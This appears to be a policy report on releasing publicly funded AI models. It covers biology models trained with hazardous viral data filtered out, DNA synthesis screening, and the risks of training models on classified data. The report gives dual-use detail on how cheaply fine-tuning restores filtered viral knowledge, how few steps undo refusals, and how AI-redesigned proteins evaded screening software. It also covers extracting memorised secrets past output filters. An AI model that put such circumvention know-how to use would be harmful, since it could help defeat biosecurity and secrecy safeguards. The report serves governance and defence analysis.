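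Another worry is that people will find abilities in the model that its developers missed. After release, users connect a model to new tools, fine-tune it on data its developers never had and give it more computing time for each problem. Tests run in December 2026 can't cover techniques invented in 2027. The Department of Energy has invited teams to make specialised versions of GS1, such as laboratory assistants and fast substitutes for simulations, and presumably hopes that they will do things the original can't. Other people can also make versions that the department would never have approved.

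Closed models also gain abilities after launch, as customers build tools around them. Outside researchers can study an open model far more closely than a closed one. A careful developer can leave a margin for surprises by releasing a model only if it is still well short of dangerous after testers fine-tune it for harmful uses. Nobody knows how large that margin should be, but the test would at least rule out a model that was already close to dangerous.

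### Who loses time when a model stays closed

Much of this dispute depends on what people would use if the government did not release its model. Commey's paper models this question mathematically, with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign intelligence services, can build, steal or copy a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, such as maintainers of open-source software, use AI to find and fix weaknesses.

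The developer can keep the model behind controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publish it at once with safeguards, or publish it at once with very few.

Under controlled access, each group finds an adequate substitute after a random delay. Commey gives each group a rate, λ (lambda), and the average delay is 1/λ years. In the baseline case, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. Commey chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them.

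The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Release gives everyone the model at once, but it benefits only the groups that would otherwise still have no substitute. If the model's usefulness to a group is q, the average gain from release is q × e^(−λt). The table shows this gain one year after release, with q set to 1 for every group.

| Group | λ | Chance of a substitute within a year | What release adds |
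|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0 | about 0% | about 1.00 |

Release adds more for defenders than for sophisticated adversaries, because a larger share of defenders would otherwise lack the capability. Commey's main result generalizes this. Controlled access gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. To compare the two groups over the whole future, Commey gives later years less weight, using a discount rate ρ (rho). A group that finds substitutes at rate λ (lambda) then has an expected time with the capability of λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). At the baseline ρ of 0.35, this is 2.09 discounted years for the adversaries and 1.90 for the defenders.

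If defenders were faster, the result would reverse. In one of Commey's examples, λ is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, and release adds nearly four times as much for adversaries as for defenders.

Release may be a bad idea even when it favours defenders over spies, because the table shows opportunistic attackers gaining most. Commey therefore weighs the value of better defences and other benefits, such as privacy and competition, against the harm from each group and a one-off penalty because nobody can recall the weights. On the baseline numbers, giving selected defenders a head start of about 1.7 years comes out slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards, followed by controlled access and then release with few safeguards.

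Commey then tried 2,048 other combinations of numbers. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start in 31%, controlled access in 18% and release with few safeguards in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32% of combinations, almost as often as safeguarded release. The department therefore can't use the model to decide whether to publish GS1, but it can use it to identify what it would need to find out.

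### How soon rivals release an equivalent

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries wait about a year for a substitute. The evidence suggests a shorter wait for general abilities. In tests that Commey cites, reported in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in the institute's 2025 tests. Strong open releases have continued since then, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

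A rival's open release reaches defenders and opportunistic attackers as well as spies. Commey's model treats each group's search as independent and leaves out events that supply everyone on the same day. If an equivalent open model that everyone can use appears after six months on average, each group's λ rises by 2. After a year, release then adds only 0.05 for sophisticated adversaries, 0.07 for defenders and 0.14 for opportunistic attackers, so withholding makes little difference to anyone. The adversaries' advantage under controlled access also shrinks, from about two months of discounted time to nine days. Fast rivals therefore weaken both the case for withholding a model and Commey's warning that withholding hurts defenders.

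Some groups would still be able to use a released model sooner than others. If a new model needs 64 chips, an intelligence service can run it within days, while a small hospital may never be able to. Commey recognises this and counts a group as having a substitute only when the group can use it.

Models with general abilities close to GS1's are probably already available. Anyone can download *Intern-S1-Pro*, a science model with about a trillion weights from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights within a week of the GS1 announcement. Withholding a model of similar quality would delay hardly anyone who can run one of these.

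GS1 may learn skills from the laboratories that rivals lack, because the department has asked especially for research workflows that standard AI tests cover poorly. If λ for such a skill were 0.1, meaning an average wait of ten years, release would add 0.90 for every group after one year. The decision would then depend almost entirely on whether the skill was dangerous. Skill at repairing climate simulations would be safe to publish, but skill at simulating how explosives compress metal might not be. The department would therefore need to estimate the wait for each sensitive ability separately. The institute's figures would help little because they cover only hacking.

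### Public models elsewhere and American sharing rules

Switzerland has gone further towards openness than the Department of Energy plans to. In September 2025, the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They published the training data and code as well as the weights, so outsiders can examine the data and, with enough computing power, train the model again. The plans for GS1 include publishing the weights and some of the workbench material, but not necessarily all the training data. Arcee lets contributors keep ownership of their material and set terms for its use, which may make full publication impossible. The Swiss developers also took less of a risk, because Apertus was trained on public text and was well behind the leading commercial models when it came out.

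The United Arab Emirates has relied more on licences. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi, has released its Falcon models since 2023, including one with 180 billion weights whose licence forbids certain uses and requires companies to get permission before offering it as a hosted service. A cloud company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will probably respect such terms, but an anonymous user who already intends to break the law has no reason to.

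US policy also leans towards sharing. In Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to share custom-built AI code with each other, including models and their weights. It also encouraged them to publish the code as open-source software where law, contracts and security allow. The memorandum does not cover national security systems. Sharing saves money because one agency need not pay for a program that another already has.

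The Department of Energy already publishes some of its laboratories' expertise as software. Its free *Genesis Agent Skills* package gives AI coding tools specialised technical guidance from the laboratories, according to *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research*. None of the three nuclear weapons laboratories is among the ten named as contributors.

It is unclear whether M-25-21 applies to GS1, which a company is building from its own earlier models. If it does, the department could withhold the weights under the security exception, but it would first need evidence of a risk. The published plan for GS1 includes no test for such a risk.

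## Publicly funded biology models and the data behind them

GS1 will start in other fields, but biotechnology is also a priority of the Genesis Mission. Warnings that a public science model could have a dangerous capability are most often about biology, because a model that helps design a vaccine may also help someone design a more harmful virus.

Most biological AI models work on sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids that can be written as a string of letters, and a genome is a much longer string in the four letters of DNA. A protein language model learns from millions of protein strings. The computer hides some of the letters and adjusts the model's weights until the model fills the gaps well. The model can then estimate whether a mutation will stop a protein from working, help predict the protein's shape or propose new sequences. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the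 Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, published the genomes of 16 working viruses that AI had designed. The viruses infect bacteria and could lead to new treatments, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

Governments paid for much of the data behind biology models. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs a virus database that holds more than ten million distinct sequences from viruses found in people. The Arc Institute trained its genome model, Evo 2, partly on bacterial DNA from a collection run by the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute. A company can buy chips, but it can't quickly repeat decades of laboratory work by thousands of publicly funded groups. A government can therefore supply much of a biology model's capability without building the model.

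### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. The model did badly at predicting how mutations affect these viruses, which its developers took as a sign that it had learned little about them.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could undo the removal of human viruses from Evo 2's training data. They fine-tuned the version with 7 billion weights on public viral sequences, then compared its predictions with laboratory measurements of mutations in human viruses. They scored it by rank correlation, where 0 means the model's ranking of the mutations is unrelated to the measured ranking and 1 means the two match perfectly. The score rose from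 0.034 to 0.164 after 29 hours of computing on one high-end AI chip. That was close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

In their second test, they fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to the numbers inside the model without changing its weights, and got a score of 0.159. This suggests that Evo 2 had learned something useful about these viruses from the rest of biology. But the same method scored about 0.10 on Llama, a chatbot model with no training on DNA sequences, so much of the result probably came from the examples used to fit the probe.

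A correlation of 0.16 is weak, and Wei and colleagues consider Evo 2 too limited to exploit readily. They also had no unfiltered copy of the model, so they could not measure how much ability the filter had removed.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, solved that problem by training the same models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins lowered the rank correlation for viral mutations by 0.124 and left the results for other proteins almost unchanged. Filtering had a larger effect in larger models. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the viral correlation by 0.196 without the filter and by only 0.071 with it.

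The losses varied a lot between virus families. Retroviruses accounted for about 77% of the largest model's loss in performance at filling gaps in viral proteins, and they were the only family with a clear loss on the mutation test. A filter that looks effective on average may therefore do little to limit a model's abilities with a particular virus.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences. This restored average performance to the unfiltered level at every size, and even the most expensive case cost less than $80 in computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The estimate excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, which is easy for proteins because most sequences are public. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and tested the models' predictions rather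 than their ability to cause harm.

Filtering has been more durable in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested models trained on text from which dual-use biology had been removed. According to Maiwald and colleagues, filtering made the models worse at dual-use questions while largely preserving their other abilities. Restoring the lost performance in a model with 6.9 billion weights took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas undoing a model's refusals can take only a few hundred steps.

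The difference matters less in financial terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50, assuming the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to use it. A user may also be able to get around the filter by putting the missing information in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* therefore shows that filtering is much harder to undo than the alternatives, but not that it would stop a capable and determined group.

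### Restricting access to the data

An attacker needs the missing data to undo a filter, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling the data as well. Their models had to be trained on sequences from a viral family to become good at that family, and gained little from sequences from other families. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in Evo 2. After fine-tuning on related species, it quickly learned to model sequences from a species it had not seen, but it did much worse when a whole genus, the next larger grouping, was held out. Data restrictions might therefore work if they covered a wide group of related viruses, but restricting a single species would achieve little.

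Under tiered access, most biological data would stay open, but researchers would have to apply for the most sensitive part. NIH already handles much human genetic data this way to protect privacy. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed controls for pathogen data in 2026, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the governance of biological data as a distinct part of prevention. Tiers would probably be most useful for data that laboratories haven't produced yet, since copies of the published sequences are already on computers around the world.

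Two bills in Congress would have the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, protect biotechnology and genetic data systems as critical infrastructure, according to Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026). This could make it harder for intruders to steal restricted data, but the bills would not settle which researchers may train models on that data.

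### Testing before release

Companies already test general chatbots for biological risks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. A laboratory trial that year was somewhat reassuring. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the research organisations SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice. The chatbots of late 2026 are considerably better, so the result may not hold for them.

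Specialised biology models are harder to judge. Wei and colleagues built a set of tests for them, but no one has worked out how much danger a given score indicates. A funder can know that a filtered model predicts viral mutations less well than an unfiltered one and still not know whether either is safe to publish. The Evo 2 results also suggest that testers should probe a model as well as fine-tune it.

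In the meantime, developers have to decide for themselves what to release. Maiwald and colleagues published their findings but withheld the weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code. Their team included staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute and used a public British supercomputer.

### Grant conditions and Executive Order 14292

American oversight in late 2026 rests largely on Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. The order directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. It also gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) three main tasks. One was to replace the 2024 policy on risky pathogen research within 120 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to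 Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains. All three were unfinished when Sokhansanj and Arnold reviewed progress in December 2025.

| Task | State in early December 2026 | Effect on AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the 2024 policy on risky research | New policy issued 20 July 2026; agencies and universities are still putting it into practice | Allows purely computational work unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved |
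| Replace the 2024 rules on buying synthetic DNA | New policy issued 5 November 2026; fully in force in October 2027 | Puts no limit on models, but makes some designs harder to build |
| Plan how to govern risky research without federal funding | A working group is to explore new rules and laws | None so far |

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) treats models differently from experiments. Suppose a university team uses a federal grant to train a model on viral proteins, then uses the model to design an altered virus. The policy does not prohibit this as long as the work stays on a computer, even if the design is for a new kind of biological agent. Once the team proposes to make the virus, the rules on experiments apply. The government will not fund the work if it qualifies as dangerous gain-of-function research. If it is unclear whether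 the work qualifies, an independent body reviews the proposal and advises the funding agency, ideally within 90 days.

A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and up to five years of federal life sciences funding. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. NIH's July notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), said the agency was still working with others on how to apply the policy. The order's suspension of potentially dangerous experiments continues until the new reviews are in place.

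The policy does not mention model weights or require anyone to test a biology model before publishing it. It tells universities to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. A cautious university might apply this to a model, but the text does not require it to. OSTP must also convene a group to monitor advances where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban AI from hazardous biological projects.

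Restricting laboratory work but not computer design makes some sense, since a design on a screen can't infect anyone. But grant conditions bind only grant recipients, and anyone who downloads the team's published model may have no federal grant.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order, and some laboratories make it on site with benchtop machines. Screening means checking what a customer ordered and who they are. It works the same way whether the design came from a filtered model, an unfiltered one or a textbook, so it can catch some of what the earlier controls miss.

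Screening began as a voluntary industry practice. In April 2024, OSTP required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. But suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. The November 2026 policy adds outside checks, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Grant holders must buy from certified suppliers, whose screening software the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test. Suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse jobs that verified software has not authorised.

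Screening software needs constant updating. In October 2025, researchers reported that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past the software then in use. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies shipped fixes before the paper came out.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the new policy, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only newly made benchtop machines and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones.

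As with experiments, the largest gap is that private laboratories that take no federal money can buy synthetic DNA from anyone. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. The idea has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter for mandatory screening. Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to sign, because they compete with firms that save money by not screening.

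A law would apply only within the United States, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own screening measures.

### The cost to medicine

Developers of vaccines and antiviral drugs are among the people who most need good models of dangerous viruses. Leaving viral data out of a model's training makes it worse at the tasks they need it for, and a three-month review is a long delay during an outbreak. Norman and Bailey, writing in *Nature*, want policy on dual-use virology to account for AI but also to recognise the benefits of genetically modifying viruses.

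The July policy partly addresses this objection. It permits the development of vaccines and other medical countermeasures and restricts almost no computational research. In a declared emergency, or when national security requires it, agencies can ask for a review within 30 days. However, reviewers will still have to decide which vaccine experiments might make a virus more dangerous, and some useful projects will probably be delayed or never start.

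Filtering out viral proteins seems to do little harm to the rest of medicine. In experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, models that had seen no viral proteins gained 99% as much from growing larger as unfiltered models did when predicting mutations in other proteins, so a company designing a cancer drug would hardly notice the difference. Developers can also filter narrowly. In a model with 650 million weights, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which make up 0.11% of the database, had nearly two-thirds of the effect of removing 4.8% of it.

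Vaccine researchers benefit from the low cost of reversing a filter. A laboratory with the right data could restore a public model's knowledge of a virus for less than many reagents cost. If the data were restricted too, the laboratory would first have to apply for access, and the burden would depend on how quickly officials answered. Small laboratories and those in poorer countries would probably find this hardest.

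A newer training method might avoid some of the conflict. It concentrates hazardous knowledge in a small part of the model that the developer can remove before publication. One training run then yields a full version for vetted researchers and a reduced one for everyone else. Roland and colleagues tested this approach in 2026 on language models of up to 5 billion weights. The method may not work as well for protein models, and anyone with the missing data could still try to retrain the public version.

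## Training models on classified data

The developers of a public biology model can leave dangerous material out of its training data. But defence and intelligence agencies often want a model that can draw on their secrets, and the staff who use it may include people who are not all allowed to see the same ones.

An agency can give a model classified information through retrieval or training, and the choice largely determines whether the agency can still enforce need-to-know. With retrieval, software looks up documents relevant to each question and passes them to the model along with the question. With training, engineers adjust the model's weights on the documents in advance, and material from any of them may appear in a later answer.

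### Retrieval and training

German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, gives the example of an Iraq analyst who asks an AI assistant for the latest count of American warships in the Persian Gulf. Software has already turned each passage in a library of classified reports into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The system converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to a commercial model on a secure server, which uses them to write its answer. Such systems often delete the exchange afterwards, and the model's weights never change.

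Because the lookup comes first, the software can check the user's permissions before the model receives anything. In German's example, the analyst can search a library about Iraq that contains no reports on China. A stricter system can compare the markings on each document with the user's clearance and assignments, and skip any document the user isn't allowed to see. If an official withdraws the analyst's access to a report, the next answer won't draw on it.

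Retrieval depends on correct markings, and an answer that combines several harmless passages may still reveal something secret. Because retrieval finds a few relevant passages, it suits a question about ship numbers better than one about patterns across 100,000 reports. The system must also be given access to the documents. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the three American nuclear weapons laboratories can't easily share some of their datasets with each other, which limits how useful retrieval is to them.

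A trained model can help in these cases, but every user gets the same weights. The China reports aren't stored in a separate part of the file that software could withhold from the Iraq analyst. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that if every analyst's assistant had learned all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". His description of the problem is accurate, though his company prepares documents for retrieval systems and so benefits from this view.

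### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models on classified networks had answered questions about secret material but had not been trained on it. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained in a data centre accredited for secret work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department would first run trials on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

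Using a separate copy of the model and keeping ownership of the data should help keep the secrets out of the company's public products, but these measures do little to prevent disclosure inside the department. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports a warning from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at OpenAI and Google. If the whole department used the same model, Mehta said, staff could receive information they were not cleared to see. Mehta was less worried about leaks to the public, because the military versions would be separate. That separation would not protect the secrets if someone stole the model's weights.

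The trials on unclassified data could measure both this risk and the model's performance. Engineers could plant invented secrets in the training data, then see how easily ordinary users can get the model to repeat them. Published accounts of the plan mention only tests of performance.

### How far training had gone by December 2026

No agency appears to have announced that it has trained a large language model on classified data. Most public activity has been groundwork. In May 2026 the War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on classified networks. These include networks at Impact Level 6, which carry secret data, and at Impact Level 7, an informal label for systems that hold the most closely guarded information (Breaking Defense, 2026). In July the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos announced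 an AI cloud inside data centres accredited for classified work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). On 1 December Salesforce launched a product for training models inside classified networks with no outside connection. In its announcement, the company did not name any agency that has used the product on secret data (Help Net Security, 2026, *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries*).

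AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, by the Army programme manager Brandon Stackpole, describes fine-tuning on classified libraries as already under way in secure laboratories, but names no system or agency. Some training may well be happening in secret.

The Pentagon also spent much of 2026 replacing the models on its classified networks. It had relied heavily on Anthropic until the two fell out over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. By September, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Such changes favour retrieval over training on classified data, because a new model can use an existing library of documents almost immediately, whereas engineers would have to repeat the training for each new model.

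The closest publicly known example of a model of this kind is Chandler, a shared prototype built by three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and described in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*. They used federated learning, which let them share the model's weights without moving their data. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data, software averages the copies' weights, and each laboratory continues training from the average.

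Carlson reported that by August 2026 the team had finished federated runs with models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights but had not finished a run with 70 billion. For these runs, the team split a set of recent public science papers three ways to compare the result with ordinary training. The 8-billion model took 28 hours to train, compared with 45 when one site trained on all the data. The project also has real laboratory data, including about 150 million tokens from Sandia, but its published accounts do not describe these data as classified.

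The aim is clearly to train on classified data, though. Si Hammond of the National Nuclear Security Administration told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need "to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". Federated learning would not by itself make this safe. If Sandia's copy memorises a sentence, some of it may remain in the average that the other two laboratories receive. The team still has to ensure that the model does not memorise or reproduce the data.

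### Memorisation and extraction

Researchers usually study memorisation by trying to extract memorised text from a model. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Nicholas Carlini, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) defines a passage as extractable with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly when given the k tokens that precede it in the training data. The model must choose the most likely next token at each step.

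Carlini and colleagues tested models trained on a large public collection of text, asking for 50 tokens at a time. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by about 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised this share, from 33% with 50 tokens to 65% with 450 tokens for the model with 6 billion weights. They had deliberately included a lot of repeated text in the sample, so the rates for typical text are much lower. They estimated that the model had memorised at least 1% of its training set.

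Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* that a passage that appeared ten times in training was generated about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Feldman (2026) notes in *The Collection Fallacy* that unusual wording also raises the risk of a model reproducing a passage.

Intelligence archives contain a lot of repeated text and unusual text. Analysts quote important reports in summaries, briefings and later assessments, so the most valuable secrets may also be the most repeated. Code names are unusual by design. Engineers can delete exact duplicates before training, but they will have more trouble catching the same fact stated in different words. They can also train a model on the same data more than once, as the weapons laboratories did in their tests, and each pass adds another repetition.

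The extraction test misses secrets that a model paraphrases and secrets that no document contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it. This kind of inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models. Still, a model trained on a submarine's supply deliveries, crew leave and repair orders might reveal the submarine's patrol schedule even if a censor had removed every document that stated it.

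### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a trained model. If two training runs differ only in whether they include a particular report, the probability of any output with the report can be at most e^ε times the probability without it, and the same holds in reverse. Engineers choose ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more protection. In practice the limit also includes a tiny extra allowance, δ (delta), which the calculations below leave out.

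To train a model with differential privacy, engineers cap how far each record can move the weights in a training step, then add enough random noise to hide the capped effect. The privacy guarantee covers the weights themselves, so it holds however many questions users ask the model, and even if someone steals the weights.

Suppose a report names an informant, and a model trained without it would produce that name by chance in one answer in a million. With ε = 1, training on the report can multiply that chance by at most e, or about 2.7, so the name remains extremely unlikely to appear. With ε = 8, the limit is about 3,000, so the chance could reach one answer in 335, and someone who asked many questions could expect to see the name.

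The limit applies to each record, so it weakens quickly when several records contain the same fact. With k such records, the factor becomes e^(kε).

| Documents containing the fact | Largest factor at ε = 1 | Largest factor at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | about 3,000 |
| 2 | 7.4 | about 8.9 million |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 5.5 × 10^34 |

In the worst case, with ten documents and ε = 1, the informant's name could appear in 2.2% of answers. With two documents and ε = 8, the formula allows any probability up to 100%, so it provides no guarantee. Models trained with a fairly high ε often resist the known extraction methods much better than these worst-case figures suggest, but an agency protecting an informant's life may want a guarantee.

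An agency could set ε at 0.1 for each document, which would limit the combined effect of ten documents to a factor of 2.7. It could also treat everything about one informant as a single record, if it could find all of it. Both require more noise, which makes the model worse. For example, Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights released in 2025, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google detected no memorisation, but the model was only about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Google cautioned that the model could still learn a fact that appeared in many sequences.

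Differential privacy does not suit intelligence work well. It hides information that appears only once in the training data, which may be an informant's name but may also be the only warning of an attack. It gives much less protection to a secret that appears in hundreds of documents, such as the range of a missile.

### Other ways to limit who sees what

An agency can classify a model at the highest level of anything in its training data and restrict it to people cleared for all of that data, so that no user receives a secret they aren't entitled to. But if a model were trained on 20 compartments (groups of secrets with separate access lists), only the few people with access to all 20 could use it, which would exclude most of the analysts it was meant for.

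If an agency trains a separate model for each classification level, people without Top Secret clearances can still use one. The agency trains the Secret model only on material classified Secret or below, and the Top Secret model on everything. It pays for each round of training and testing, and pays again when it changes vendor. Users of the Secret model also don't benefit from the Top Secret material. Training by level doesn't enforce need-to-know within a level, since an Iraq analyst and a China analyst may both have Top Secret clearances but not be allowed to see each other's material.

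Add-on weights come closer to solving that. Engineers leave the main model alone and train a small set of extra weights on one compartment's documents, and software loads only the add-ons that a user is allowed to use. Add-ons take up little space: when Edward Hu and colleagues introduced a common version of the method in 2021, an add-on for the 350-gigabyte GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes. But when a user has access to several compartments, add-ons that were trained separately can interfere with each other, and 20 of them can combine in over a million ways, far too many to test. Small add-ons also tend to learn less than full training would. And they can't learn connections between two compartments unless someone trains an add-on on both, which only people with access to both could then use.

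Output filters check each answer before the user sees it. Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that a filter could block every exact copy of training text and still let the content through when users asked for it in a slightly different style. A stricter filter would block more legitimate answers. Feldman considers memorisation increasingly manageable with filters, differential privacy, records of outputs and deliberate attempts to extract secrets before launch. However, Feldman is mainly concerned with personal information, and software can recognise a phone number or an address quite well. A missile's range looks like any other number, so the filter would need a list of secrets to block it, and spies would want that list.

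Unlearning means further training to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. It costs far less than training a new model, but it may damage related knowledge, and an agency can't easily confirm that it worked. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts the models had supposedly unlearned. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on other facts left out of the retraining. Unlearning may reduce accidental disclosures, but it would be reckless to rely on it when moving a model to a less secure network.

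Stackpole's design combines training on classified data with retrieval. The model has to find and cite a document for every answer instead of relying on what it learned in training. This helps analysts check its answers, but the classified information remains in the weights, and a user might get the model to answer from it without citing a document.

A more cautious approach is to train the model on material that every user may see and supply the secrets through retrieval. Scale AI's Defense Llama, which runs on classified American networks, was fine-tuned on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and intelligence style guides, according to Feldman. A model like this can learn how to write a military briefing without learning any secrets. It misses patterns that only training on the secret reports could teach, and it is unclear how useful those patterns are. To find out, the Pentagon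 would need to compare the two approaches on the same tasks at the same level of classification.

### What NSPM-11 orders

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. The White House groups the memorandum's policy under adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies must get the best models quickly, fit them to their missions, test and secure them, and keep commanders responsible for their use. They must also make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially change a system they depend on.

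The memorandum does not mention training on classified data, but it lets agencies build their own models, which would lead to such training. An agency that customises or develops a model must make it available across the national security agencies "where possible". An agency that trains a model on its own secrets will therefore face pressure to share it, even though the need-to-know principle calls for restricting access.

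Older rules, however, discourage agencies from training models themselves. Guidance issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in November 2024 distinguishes training, which modifies a model, from attaching a search tool, which leaves the weights unchanged. If an agency modifies a model using protected data, such as information about Americans, it must follow its usual rules on querying, keeping and sharing that data. Feldman argues that those rules make no sense for weights because they assume separate records that staff can look up and delete. He expects cautious lawyers to read the guidance as ruling out in-house training, leaving agencies with commercial models that they can't inspect or adapt. He proposes legal protection for models built with verifiable privacy safeguards.

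Feldman is right that nobody can delete one report from a model's weights, which is a reason to worry about the training as well as the rules. VaultGemma suggests that verifiable safeguards can make a model less capable. It is also unclear which guidance still applies, because NSPM-11 rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance" without listing which documents that covered.

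The order most directly relevant to leaks concerns sharing between networks. It gave the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretaries of War and Energy and the Director of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to start joint exchanges of data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves". They do not appear to have announced any publicly. A classified annex, due a month before that deadline, may contain the details.

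### Moving a model between enclaves

Moving a model to a more highly classified network is fairly simple. An agency can copy an unclassified open-weight model onto a Secret network after checking it for malicious code, because the model contains nothing that the network's users may not see. Moving it back is harder if engineers have trained it on the Secret network.

Suppose analysts fine-tune a model on Secret reports about shipping, and a logistics office on an unclassified network asks for a copy because the model is unusually good at spotting delays. A reviewer could read a document, black out the secret paragraphs and approve the rest, but can't do this with a model's billions of numbers. Testers could ask the model thousands of questions and find no secrets, and the next user might still find one with a different prompt. If the office received the model, every secret it could reproduce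 would have spilled at once, even if nobody had yet asked for it.

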